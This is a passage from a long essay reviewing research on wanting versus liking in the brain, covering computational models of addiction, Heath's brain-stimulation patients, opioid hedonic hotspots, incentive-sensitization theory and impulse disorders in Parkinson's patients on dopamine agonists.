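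The experimenters again recorded from the ventral pallidum. Without drugs, the cells responded most to the first cue, which gives the most information about what is coming. Amphetamine shifted the balance toward the second cue, as did a series of large doses that had ended a month earlier, and the two together had the largest effect. The shift appeared on the first presentations, before the rats could have learned anything new, and the cells' response to the sugar itself stayed the same.

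This result supports the κ model only if rats want the second cue more than the first. The videos suggest that they do, since the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during the second cue.

### An error that never reaches zero

Redish's model starts from the fact that a fully expected reward produces no prediction error. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) illustrates this with a soda machine. If you get exactly the soda you paid for, you learn nothing, but you still enjoy drinking it.

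Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the user knows what to expect. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the brain will register every dose as better than expected. Redish's equation, in simplified notation, is:

δ = max{ r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D }

D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes, and "max" means that δ, the prediction error, is the larger of the two values in the braces, so it can never fall below D. Since any positive error raises the learner's estimate, the estimated value of whatever leads to the drug grows without limit.

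This floor is essential. If the drug just added D to the reward, the learner would raise its estimate until the larger reward was no longer a surprise, and then stop. (When Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted Redish's ideas to a program playing the video game Snake, their "drug" was only a fruit with a larger reward.)

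In Redish's simulations, each dose brought an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of just 0.025. At first the simulated user took the drug for its ordinary reward, and D gradually made the choice more compulsive. After more experience, the user would pass up the drug only for a larger alternative reward. Raising the cost reduced drug use, but only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Real users also respond to prices and alternatives. Redish suggests that this may be why paying people to stay off cocaine helps but does not always work.

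Redish thought it highly unlikely that a drug's value grows forever, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. He ran a version of his simulation in which dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose. All values stayed finite, and the simulated user behaved in much the same way. In his later account, he also mentions the possibility that the brain rescales its values, so that the drug's growing value appears as a decline in the value of everything else.

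Redish's model makes two testable predictions about dopamine and learning. One is that an experienced user should have a burst of dopamine at the cue and another at the drug, whereas a familiar natural reward produces a burst only at the cue. Paul Phillips and colleagues had already found both bursts in rats trained with cocaine. This is weak support for the model because cocaine raises dopamine chemically whether or not the rest of the model is right.

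The other prediction concerns blocking, a standard effect in animal learning. If a tone already predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the same food, the animal learns little about the light. The tone already leads the animal to fully expect the food, so there is no prediction error to drive new learning. Cocaine should always produce an error of at least D, so the animal should learn about the light anyway.

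Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested Redish's prediction in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine by poking their noses into a hole. One group heard a tone with each injection for several sessions, and then got the tone and a light together. The other group had no tone in the early sessions, but later got the same tone and light. Afterwards, only the rats that had not had the early tone would press a lever to turn on the light. In the other rats, the tone had blocked learning about the light, which Redish had predicted would not happen.

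This is strong evidence against a floor that always holds, but it does not show that cocaine adds nothing to the prediction error. The familiar tone may have drawn the rats' attention away from the light, in which case they would have learned little about the light regardless of their dopamine response.

### One reward, three learners

A simple task shows how the two mechanisms differ. A cue comes on, a reward of 1 follows, and the trial ends, so there is no later value to count. The learning rate is 0.1 and the cue's value starts at 0.

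For a normal learner, the first prediction error is 1, which raises the value to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, which raises it to 0.19. The steps keep shrinking, and the value levels off at 1.

In Redish's model with D at 0.1, the first error is 1.1 and the value rises to 0.11. It passes 1 on the 23rd trial. From then on the error stays at its floor of 0.1, so the value rises by 0.01 on every trial. (Without the floor it would have leveled off at 1.1.)

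In the κ model the animal learns normally, and κ matters only when the animal meets the cue in a new state. The last column of the table gives the pull if a drug raises κ to 3 just before the next encounter.

| Trials completed | Normal value | Value in Redish's model, D = 0.1 | Pull at the next encounter, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 3.00 |
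| 223 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Redish's learner takes 223 trials to reach a value of 3, while a fully trained animal in the κ model reaches the same level in a single encounter.

The two models also differ in what happens when the drug is gone. If κ returns to 1, the cue's pull is back to 1 the next time the animal meets it. Redish's learner still has a stored value of 3. If it meets the cue again and gets only the ordinary reward, the error is 1 − 3, or −2, and the value falls to 2.8. It would take dozens of such trials to bring the value close to 1, and a learner that stayed away from the cue would never correct it.

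Even this may make recovery look too easy. Redish notes that dopamine cells respond much less to a missing reward than to an unexpected one, and that models of this type explain poorly why an extinguished habit comes back.

### Teaching signal or motivation?

The two models reflect a long dispute about what dopamine does. On the teaching account, dopamine carries the prediction error and so changes what the animal will do next time. On the motivational account, it makes the animal more drawn to whatever is in front of it now.

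Some researchers who see dopamine as a teaching signal have tried to include incentive salience in their account. Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed that a cue's pull is the same thing as its learned value. Redish agrees that value is more like wanting than liking. He thinks an animal needs dopamine to learn what to want, but that dopamine does not directly encode wanting. Zhang and colleagues call McClure's proposal a useful first step, but object that a learned value cannot jump before the animal has had anything new to learn from.

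Good evidence supports the teaching account. Schultz's recordings show that dopamine cells respond to surprising rewards and stop responding to expected ones, as a prediction error should. Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning, so in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this with a blocking experiment. They used light to activate dopamine cells in rats just as an expected sugar reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. The artificial burst of dopamine had acted as a prediction error, much as Redish supposed a drug would.

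The evidence for the motivational account is just as direct. Amphetamine makes a cue more powerful on its first presentation, before the drug could have affected what the animal learned about it. Some learning also survives a severe loss of dopamine, since the lesioned rats described earlier still learned to gape at a sweet drink that had made them ill. However, learning to pursue a reward may depend more on dopamine than learning to avoid something does.

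Other findings fit both accounts. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt pushed the activity of rats' dopamine cells below its resting level when the rats had enough sodium. When they were short of it, the same taste produced peaks larger than those the researchers had previously seen with sugar. This change could reflect motivation, but a teaching signal would change in the same way if salt counts as a positive reward for a rat that needs it. Only the jump in pull before the rat tastes the salt is hard to explain with a pure teaching account.

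Dopamine probably contributes to both learning and wanting. Steinberg's experiments and those with amphetamine each changed dopamine directly, and their results are compatible. A drug could therefore inflate a cue's learned value over many doses and also strengthen the cue's immediate pull. The dispute is not settled, though, and *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) raises the broader concern that current models of addiction, including those built on prediction errors, may be fundamentally at odds with the experience of living with it.

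Neither model contains a term for pleasure. In both, r is only what the learner treats the reward as worth, and Redish states that δ is not equivalent to pleasure. The models can therefore explain how an animal might come to want a reward more, but they do not predict whether it will enjoy the reward more. A rise in κ describes both a salt-deprived rat that has come to enjoy salt and a rat on amphetamine that enjoys sugar no more than before.

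## Does driving the brain's reward system directly feel good?

Researchers have stimulated reward circuits with electrodes, lasers and drugs and checked for signs of pleasure. Most of their subjects were rats, but a few were people, who could say what they felt.

### Eating without extra enjoyment

James Olds inferred that his rats liked the electrical current because they worked for it, and he called the brain sites where it had this effect "pleasure centers". In his 2001 review *Pleasures of the brain*, Berridge finds a more careful version of this inference in the work of Peter Shizgal, a leading researcher on brain stimulation. Shizgal proposed that current in the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, creates a signal that encourages an animal to continue whatever it is doing, and that the animal feels pleasure if the signal becomes the focus of its conscious attention. Berridge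 suspects that many of Shizgal's colleagues believed something similar but avoided saying so explicitly. Berridge himself thinks the current produces wanting without pleasure.

In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found a way to test these two views. Electric current in the lateral hypothalamus often makes a rat eat, even when the experimenter controls the switch. Margules and Olds (1962), in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, had found that every rat whose electrode made it eat would also stimulate itself at a high rate. Some researchers thought the current made rats eat by making food taste better. If so, a rat should lick its lips more at a sweet taste while the current is on.

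Berridge and Valenstein scored the rats' facial expressions, as in the experiments on dopamine. The current did not increase liking reactions to sweetness, even in rats that ate eagerly during stimulation. If anything, the rats showed more disgust. The current had made them want food without making them enjoy it more.

This is strong evidence that the current doesn't make food taste better, but weaker evidence about whether the current itself feels good, because a pleasant sensation need not improve the taste of food. Someone enjoying music, for example, may not like a dry biscuit any more than usual. Berridge accepts that an electrode could produce a pleasure of its own, and he looks for evidence of this in humans.

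### What Heath's patients reported

In 1950, physicians at Tulane University in New Orleans, led by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, began a program of electrical brain stimulation. It lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients, according to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000). Heath first hoped to treat schizophrenia, and he was particularly interested in the septal region, an area deep in the front half of the brain that earlier research had linked to pleasure.

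Heath was convinced that his patients enjoyed the stimulation, but he recorded rather flat descriptions from them. In a 1996 book that Berridge quotes, he recalled that patients usually said only that they felt good and that he must have done something. When he pressed them, they repeated that they just felt good. Their attitudes changed more noticeably. They became warmer toward the people around them and talked about pleasant subjects. Heath fairly remarked that most people would struggle to describe pleasure any better.

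Berridge suggests that "I feel good" might also describe a sudden surge of wanting. If people, places and things all became more attractive, and the patient felt a strong urge to press the button again, he might well say he felt good. This is possible, but it makes the wanting account hard to refute. If "I feel good" can count as a report of wanting, it isn't clear what a patient could have said, short of crying out with delight, to show that he was enjoying himself.

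Heath himself concluded from two patients, described in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. José Delgado, in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, describes a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes attacks of sleep, who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. His favorite button, which stimulated the septal region, made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a practical reason to press it.

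Heath's other patient, who had epilepsy, enjoyed septal stimulation, but he also kept pressing a button that made him irritable. According to Heath, this button almost brought back a memory, and the patient kept pressing it in the hope of recalling the memory fully. His behavior alone would have suggested that he enjoyed the effect.

### The case of B-19

Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and suicidal depression. Heath set out to change his sexual orientation. The man had a device that let him stimulate his own brain for limited periods. He stimulated the septal region 1,200 times in three hours on one occasion and 1,500 times on another. He protested whenever the experimenters took the device away.

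*Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that the stimulation gave the patient, B-19, "pleasure, euphoria, relaxation", confidence and sexual motivation. Berridge doubts that B-19 ever said the current itself was pleasant. Heath's account records no exclamation of delight, or even a remark that it felt nice. The current aroused B-19 and gave him a compulsion to masturbate, but even a thousand presses did not bring him to orgasm unless he also masturbated or had sex. It also made him respond to things that had not excited him before, such as heterosexual pornography. Berridge concludes that the electrode made B-19 want sexual pleasure without supplying it.

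Berridge suspects that Heath inferred the pleasure from the pressing, as Olds had done with his rats, and that B-19 may have made the same inference about himself. In his later review of emotion and motivation, Berridge cites evidence that people who try to explain an emotional choice may construct a false explanation. But he also notes that paying close attention to a pleasure can weaken it, so a patient under questioning could also have reported too little pleasure.

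Berridge's doubts are reasonable, though he may take them too far. Moan and Heath state that B-19 reported pleasure and that they also observed it, and sexual arousal can be pleasant without an orgasm. Evidence that the pleasure was strong enough to explain 1,500 presses is harder to find. Berridge writes that people with rewarding electrodes generally don't report "intense pleasure thrills."

The experiment was also badly compromised, because B-19 had good reason to tell the experimenters what they hoped to hear. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*. Heath paid a prostitute to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory, with wires still running from B-19's head, and presented the result as a successful treatment.

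Valenstein criticized Heath's research in his 1973 book *Brain Control*, almost two decades before his rat experiment with Berridge. He later accused Heath of running experiments without controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". Without a comparison, such as a button that secretly did nothing, we can't separate the effect of the current from those of expectation, attention and the strange setting.

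It is also uncertain which part of the brain Heath was stimulating. He later acknowledged that his "septal" electrodes were in other structures, including the nucleus accumbens, as often as in the septum. This matters because circuits for wanting and for liking lie close together in the accumbens.

The program also harmed some patients. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, a 2021 review, accepts that patients felt pleasure but reports poor treatment results and high rates of early complications such as infections and seizures. In *Dr. Robert G. Heath*, O'Neal, Baker and colleagues (2017) write that the research was highly controversial even before current ethical standards came into force. Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, defends him. In *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim of Presentism?*, she tells History News Network that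 she thinks his critics judge him by the standards of a later time, but even if she is right about his character, that does not make his data any better.

### A woman with an electrode for pain

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes another much-discussed case, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a region that relays sensations to the rest of the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, not to produce pleasure, and she could adjust the current herself.

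Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. They grew stronger with continuous stimulation at 75% of the maximum, and she often added short bursts at full strength. Like B-19, she became aroused but did not reach orgasm. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces a passage in which her doctors call this a "pleasurable response". Berridge omits that phrase when he quotes their paper.

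When the doctors observed a session, however, the woman described erotic sensations mixed with an undercurrent of anxiety. She was extremely thirsty, drank a lot, and felt alternately hot and cold. Every five or ten minutes, she had an irresistible urge to briefly turn the current up to the maximum. At home she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but she soon demanded it back. Over two years, her compulsive use became associated with frequent anxiety attacks and depersonalization, the sense of being detached from oneself.

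Berridge sees no sign in this account of pleasure that could explain her compulsion. He notes that the doctors describe an intense thirst but no new enjoyment of drinking. The most natural reading is that she felt some pleasure, a good deal of discomfort, and an urge out of proportion to either. Her requests for help fit that reading, although people also ask for help in resisting things they enjoy. The electrode gave her a little pain relief too, which may have added to its appeal.

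Stimulation through an electrode can sometimes feel good. Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who had an electrode in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement. Switching the device on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he became fond of it. Berridge does not deny that such cases are possible, but he claims that intense pleasure is not the usual result, even among the people who stimulated themselves most eagerly. He considers B-19 and the woman with the thalamic electrode among the strongest cases for a pleasure electrode, but finds neither convincing.

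### Wanting what hurts

In all these cases, the patients might still have kept pressing because of some pleasure they could not describe. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) makes that explanation less likely, because the rats in the study pursued something that hurt.

The experimenters worked on the central amygdala, a small brain region involved in both fear and the pursuit of rewards. They used a virus to make its cells sensitive to light, then activated the cells with a laser through a thin optical fiber. A metal rod in the chamber shocked any rat that touched it. An ordinary rat soon learns to avoid the rod and may push bedding over it. In the experimental group, the laser came on when a rat encountered the rod.

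These rats touched the rod again and again, receiving a shock each time, and climbed over a barrier when the experimenters put one in the way. They also pursued cues that had come to predict the shock. But they still flinched and pulled back when the shock came, so the laser had apparently not made it painless.

The laser's effect depended on the situation, which is easier to explain if it amplified motivation than if it felt so wonderful that the rats put up with the shocks to get it. A laser that was simply pleasant should make almost anything paired with it attractive, but the rats did not become attracted to harmless objects when the experimenters paired them with the laser. When the experimenters used it while rats were learning to fear a cue, it increased the rats' defensive reactions.

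Like the salt lever in the experiments on salt-deprived rats, the rod attracted animals that had good reason to avoid it. But the salt-deprived rats also came to like the salt, whereas nothing suggests that Warlow's rats came to like the shocks. Their flinching does not rule out some pleasure, but the experiment is the clearest demonstration that a hijack can create an attraction to something that remains unpleasant.

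### Hedonic hotspots

A hijack might instead target liking. Opioids such as morphine are the most promising way to do this in rats. In an experiment that Berridge describes, Susana Peciña injected a tiny drop of morphine into the shell, or outer layer, of rats' nucleus accumbens. Within minutes, the rats made more liking reactions to a bittersweet taste.

To find out where the morphine worked, Peciña used Fos, a protein that builds up in many brain cells after a drug activates them. She stained thin slices of brain so that cells rich in Fos turned dark. The dark patch around each injection, which she and Berridge called a Fos plume, showed how far the drug's effect had spread. She compared the plumes with the rats' reactions to map the sites where morphine increased liking.

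The first map put the site toward the back of the shell. In *Hedonic hot spot in nucleus accumbens shell* (2005), Peciña and Berridge made a finer map with DAMGO, a drug that activates mu opioid receptors. They found the site toward the front and top of the inner part of the shell. It measured about one cubic millimeter, roughly a tenth of the rat's accumbens. Researchers call a site like this a hedonic hotspot. If it scales with brain size, the human version would be about a cubic centimeter.

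The same year, Kyle Smith and Berridge mapped a second, slightly smaller hotspot, about 0.8 cubic millimeters, at the back of the ventral pallidum, the region where cells had responded to the salt tone. The table shows DAMGO's effects in and around the two hotspots. Its accumbens figures come from *Opioid hedonic hotspot in nucleus accumbens shell* (2014), by Daniel Castro and Berridge, and its findings on eating come from the two earlier maps.

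| Where the drug acts | Liking reactions to sugar | Eating |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot at the front of the accumbens shell | At least doubled | Increased |
| Back half of the accumbens shell | Fell by about half | Increased |
| Hotspot at the back of the ventral pallidum | Increased | Increased |
| Front of the ventral pallidum | Decreased | Decreased |

Moving the injection a short distance can therefore reverse its effect on liking. In the back half of the accumbens shell, DAMGO made rats eat more but reduced their liking reactions, much as electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus had done. Over most of the inner shell, opioids increase the desire for food without making it more enjoyable, so they are not simply pleasure chemicals, any more than dopamine is.

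The two hotspots also depend on each other to increase liking. In *Opioid limbic circuit for reward* (2007), Smith and Berridge stimulated one hotspot with DAMGO while blocking opioid receptors in the other. Blocking either one prevented the extra liking. But stimulating the accumbens still made the rats eat more, even when opioid receptors in the ventral pallidum were blocked. A partial or slightly misplaced opioid hijack would therefore be more likely to increase wanting than liking.

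Drugs other than opioids can also increase liking. Berridge describes a hindbrain site where benzodiazepines, the family of tranquilizers that includes diazepam, make rats react more positively to sweetness. The ventral pallidum is unusual because damage there also impairs normal pleasure. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, does not seem to remove pleasure, even though the region responds to many enjoyable things.

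### Would an opioid hijack bring rest?

A device that could stimulate the hotspots precisely might seem to offer the contentment that electrodes usually fail to provide. *Are wireheads happy?* (Alexander, 2010) quotes a website about wireheading, whose author argues that too much dopamine brings urgency, whereas activating mu-opioid receptors in the ventral pallidum "induces emotionally self-sufficient bliss". Someone in that state would presumably need nothing else and have no reason to seek more.

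The hotspot experiments support part of this claim. Mu-opioid drugs injected into the ventral pallidum can greatly increase liking, but only toward the back of the region. The rats in these tests already had something sweet in their mouths, so the experiments show that the drug intensified an existing pleasure, not that it would produce bliss by itself. Berridge also leaves open whether each manipulation that raises liking reactions produces a conscious feeling.

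The evidence for self-sufficiency is worse. When opioids increased liking in either hotspot, the rats ate more rather than settling down contentedly. Animals will also work for opioid injections into the accumbens and related sites, and they return to places where they received them, so the injections attract them even without food. One would expect this if wanting normally follows liking, as Rolls argues.

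These experiments don't show that the rats were in a state of craving, since a rat that eats more because the food is delicious might be content during the meal. Single injections also cannot show how an animal would behave if the stimulation never stopped. A rat with a permanent supply that took no effort to obtain might eventually rest. But the experiments give no reason to assume that it would, and they count against the idea that liking *by itself* switches wanting off.

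Alexander applies his conclusion to wireheads in general, imagining that he finds a black-market brain surgeon and ends up no happier, only desperate to keep the device running. That is a reasonable prediction for a device that drives the dopamine system, although the human cases suggest that the patient might also get some pleasure. A device that stimulated both opioid hotspots might be much more enjoyable, but the patient would probably still want to keep using it, and the surgeon would have a much smaller target. Alexander quotes a similar explanation of why pleasure is harder to produce than desire: several opioid sites must act together to increase liking, while the brain has several separate pathways for wanting.

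The rats that had lost most of their dopamine and then received diazepam came closest to contented rest. Their liking had increased, but their wanting had almost disappeared, so they would have starved without a stomach tube.

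## Does addiction raise wanting while liking stays the same?

Drugs are the most common way for people to stimulate their reward systems directly. Some people take them for years, so studying addiction can show how repeated hijacking changes wanting and liking.

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. This doesn't explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Nor does it explain why people often relapse months or years after getting through withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, proposed the incentive-sensitization theory, in which addiction is mainly a problem of excessive wanting.

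### From repeated doses to craving

The theory starts from sensitization, an effect that researchers studied in animals in the 1980s. A drug's effects often weaken with repeated use, which is called tolerance. But when rats repeatedly received amphetamine or cocaine, with gaps between doses, the same dose made them run about more and released more dopamine than it had at first. This sensitization can last for months or years after the final dose.

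Robinson and Berridge combined this finding with their view that dopamine generates wanting but not liking. If repeated drug use makes the dopamine system lastingly more reactive, then drug cues should trigger stronger and stronger wanting, even in someone who quit long ago. Learning directs most of this extra wanting toward the drug and its cues. Liking depends on other circuits, so it need not change.

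They missed the connection at first because they still thought dopamine produced pleasure. If it did, sensitized users should enjoy each dose more and could take less, which didn't seem to fit addiction.

Opioids such as heroin are a harder case. Some researchers deny that opioids raise dopamine or that dopamine is necessary for opioid addiction. In their 2024 review, Robinson and Berridge reply that opioids increase dopamine indirectly, by suppressing cells that restrain the dopamine cells, and that heroin cues strongly activate the same circuits in users. But opioids can also act on the hedonic hotspots, so they may increase a heroin user's liking too.

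Sensitization does not happen to everyone. Genes, sex hormones and past stress affect how susceptible an animal is. Among people who try heroin, 25 to 40% become addicted. Robinson and Berridge accept that many others take drugs for ordinary reasons, such as fitting in or enjoying themselves, and can stop if they choose.

A sensitized dopamine system overreacts to cues but isn't overactive all the time, so craving tends to come in bursts. Stress or a vivid mental image of taking the drug can set off a burst or make it worse. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically have little craving during most of a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but it rises as landing approaches.

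The theory does not require liking to fall, though the researchers who proposed it helped create that impression. In 1993 they wrote that users often like drugs less as they come to want them more, and they drew a diagram in which pleasure declined. They now say they drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who saw users' rising doses as a sign of fading pleasure. But users might also take more because they have become tolerant to a drug's unpleasant effects. The theory requires only that the gap between wanting and liking widen, which can happen while liking stays the same.

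### Ten years of drinking

The best long-term test in people is a study of alcohol. King, Vena and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder*, recruited 190 healthy light and heavy drinkers aged 21 to 35. The participants drank alcohol in one laboratory session (about four American standard drinks for someone weighing 70 kilograms) and a placebo in another. Neither they nor the staff knew which was which. The researchers repeated both sessions five and ten years later.

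During each session, participants marked on a scale how much they liked the effect they were feeling and whether they would like more of what they had drunk. The researchers subtracted the placebo ratings from the alcohol ratings.

Of the 184 people who completed the study, 39 had an alcohol use disorder in the final year. These 39 had reported more liking than the others from the start. Over the decade, their wanting increased relative to the other group's (p = 0.001), while their liking stayed high and its rise was not statistically significant. The ratings of people without a disorder started low and changed little.

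This is roughly what incentive-sensitization theory predicts, but the study separates wanting from liking less clearly than it first appears to. The estimated rise in liking was about half the rise in wanting, and King and colleagues give its p-value as 0.104 in their text and 0.068 in a table, not far from the usual cutoff of 0.05. They do not report a test of whether the two increases differed. The people who developed a disorder also found alcohol more stimulating over the years, and the researchers count stimulation among its pleasurable effects. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against a decline in the pleasure of drinking than against an increase.

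The question about wanting was also narrower than the theory. It asked how much people consciously wanted more after they had already been drinking, whereas the theory is mainly about wanting that a cue triggers, which can happen when a person is sober and may not be conscious.

Ray, Green and Grodin (2021) point out in their editorial on the study, *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans*, that the participants were mostly White and well educated, with few other drug problems. Only nine of the 39 had a severe disorder. The three researchers accept the result as support for incentive sensitization in some drinkers, but argue that distress could still become the main motive in more severe cases. This caution is reasonable, because people with many symptoms are the most likely to have lost the pleasure of drinking.

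### Choosing a drug that feels like nothing

The cocaine users who kept choosing a dose they could not tell from saline are a more extreme example of choices not matching feelings. Marian Fischman, who studied them, said they often insisted they had tried both options equally.

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) found a similar result with morphine. In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, five volunteers with a history of heroin use could press a lever for injections. According to Robinson and Berridge, the volunteers worked for a very low dose that they described as a placebo with no effects, but they did not work for a real placebo. Lamb and colleagues concluded that euphoria or liking does not seem to be what keeps people pressing for morphine.

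Other drug choices seem to follow pleasure. In *Individual differences in the reinforcing and subjective effects of amphetamine and diazepam* (1986), people who consistently chose amphetamine over a placebo reported euphoria, while those who avoided it reported anxiety and depression. People who chose diazepam, however, reported almost no effect, and those who did not choose it felt sedated. A 2026 review, *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder*, finds that people's ratings of a drug are often a poor guide to how much of it they will take.

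The unnoticed effect in the low-dose studies may have been wanting or liking, but the difference matters little for the question of bliss, because bliss has to be felt. The doses were deliberately tiny, though, and people who take full doses of cocaine or heroin usually feel strong effects.

### New urges in Parkinson's patients

Dopamine agonists, which treat Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine at its receptors, come closer than most recreational drugs to directly hijacking the dopamine system. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioral addictions, but some patients on agonists develop strong new urges to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex. Robinson and Berridge put the proportion at up to 45%.

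That figure is near the top of the range. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) found that about 46% of patients developed an impulse control disorder over five years. According to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*, the study followed 411 people, many of them on agonists. The disorders were about four times as common in patients who had ever taken an agonist as in those who never had, and the risk rose with the dose and the length of treatment.

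Studies that count only current problems usually find fewer cases. In Luxembourg, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found impulse control disorders in 15.4% of patients taking agonists and 6.9% of those who weren't. But the length of the study doesn't explain every low or high figure. In Brazil, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* reports symptoms in 42 of 90 patients who filled in a screening questionnaire.

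Many patients on agonists never develop these urges, so the drugs seem to cause them only in people who are already vulnerable. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found that affected patients were more likely to have had impulsive personalities or similar problems before. They also had a poorer quality of life and more depression, which could be a cause or a consequence of the compulsions, so they don't seem to be in a state of bliss.

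Robinson and Berridge attribute the urges to sensitization. Corvol and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation, because the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists, whereas sensitization should persist. The drug may cause some of the effect by strengthening wanting while it is in the body, as a raised κ would.

Scans give more direct evidence that dopamine is involved. *Compulsive drug use linked to sensitized ventral striatal dopamine transmission* (Evans, Pavese and colleagues, 2006) compared eight patients who compulsively took their own Parkinson's medication with eight who did not. A radioactive tracer that dopamine displaces from its receptors showed that the Parkinson's drug levodopa released more dopamine in the compulsive users' ventral striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens. The size of the release was related to how much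 patients said they wanted the drug, but not to how much they liked it.

The study had so few patients that it could easily have missed a modest correlation with liking, so finding none is weak evidence by itself. But Robinson and Berridge add that compulsive users do not necessarily like their medication more than other patients do. They also report that the craving can continue, or even grow, just after a dose, which is hard to explain if patients take the drug only to end an unpleasant state.

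O'Sullivan, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Cue-induced striatal dopamine release in Parkinson's disease-associated impulsive-compulsive behaviours*, also used scans to test the role of cues. They gave levodopa to 11 patients with compulsions and seven without. The groups' dopamine responses did not differ when the patients saw neutral images. When they saw reward-related images, tracer binding in the ventral striatum fell by 16.3% in the patients with compulsions and 5.8% in the others. This supports the idea that a sensitized system reacts in bursts. The result is a little at odds with the earlier scans, in which levodopa produced a difference without reward images, although the pill may itself be a cue for people who crave their medication.

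Uncertainty may add to the pull of gambling in particular. Rats are more attracted to a cue that brings a reward half the time than to one that always brings it. A learner that valued cues by their expected reward would value the unreliable cue only half as much.

### Do people take drugs to feel less bad?

The main rival to incentive sensitization is the psychologist Richard Solomon's opponent-process theory. On this theory, a drug first produces a pleasant reaction, and the brain then counters it with an unpleasant one. With repeated use the unpleasant reaction grows stronger and lasts longer, so the drug gives less pleasure, its absence feels worse, and people eventually take it mainly for relief.

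Koob (2015) argues in *The dark side of emotion* that heavy drug use weakens the brain's reward systems and activates its stress systems, and that neither returns fully to normal. The evidence comes partly from rats that could give themselves cocaine for either one or six hours a day. Those with six hours took more and more. Before their intake rose, they had already begun to need a stronger current before they would work for electrical brain stimulation. Koob treats the minimum current a rat will work for as a measure of how good or bad it feels.

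The stress chemical CRF seems to play a part. Drugs that block it reversed a similar change in nicotine and alcohol withdrawal, and they prevented dependent rats from taking extra alcohol.

These experiments show that heavy drug use changes how strongly rats respond to reward, but they don't show that the rats feel worse. A rat that needs more current before it will press may enjoy the current less, or may be less inclined to work for it. Koob writes that there is little independent evidence that wanting and liking are separate, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the experiments on taste and dopamine.

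Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to escape distress, but they doubt that this is the central problem in addiction. If it were, people should be safe from relapse once withdrawal was over. Another review, *Addiction: A Disease of Learning and Memory*, makes the same objection and adds that in animals, a new dose of the drug restarts drug use more effectively than withdrawal does. In one study of cocaine users, withdrawal was fairly mild and short, and the researchers found no lasting mood disturbance over 28 days.

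The role of CRF is also less clear than Koob suggests. The amygdala releases it in response to food as well as stress, and in some experiments raising CRF made rats pursue rewards more without any sign of distress. The rats did not avoid having their CRF raised and sometimes sought it out. A drug that blocks CRF might therefore reduce drug taking by relieving distress or by weakening wanting. Withdrawal could also make drug cues more attractive, much as hunger makes food more attractive.

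If Koob is right, someone who hijacked their own reward system would feel pleasure at first. Later the pleasure would shrink, stopping would become miserable, and the best feeling left might be relief. The alcohol study counts against this as a general rule, because drinkers who developed a disorder still enjoyed alcohol after ten years. Koob's account may fit severe addiction better, especially addiction to drugs such as opioids that cause strong withdrawal.

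### Too much dopamine or too little?

A related account holds that addiction comes from too little dopamine activity. Some brain-scan studies have found fewer D2 dopamine receptors in people with addictions, and a weaker dopamine response to stimulants. On this account, people take drugs to make up for a reward system that no longer responds to much else.

Heavy drug use may cause the shortage of receptors, because brain cells can reduce their receptors when there is too much dopamine. Some studies have found no shortage. Even people with fewer receptors often show unusually strong brain responses to drug cues.

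Robinson and Berridge think the setting explains much of the disagreement. People don't usually take cocaine in a scanner, and an unfamiliar setting can suppress a sensitized response. Users showed a sensitized dopamine response when they prepared cocaine with their usual equipment, but not in a study without the equipment. Both results fit the explanation, though defenders of the theory could also use it to account for any scan that finds no sensitization.

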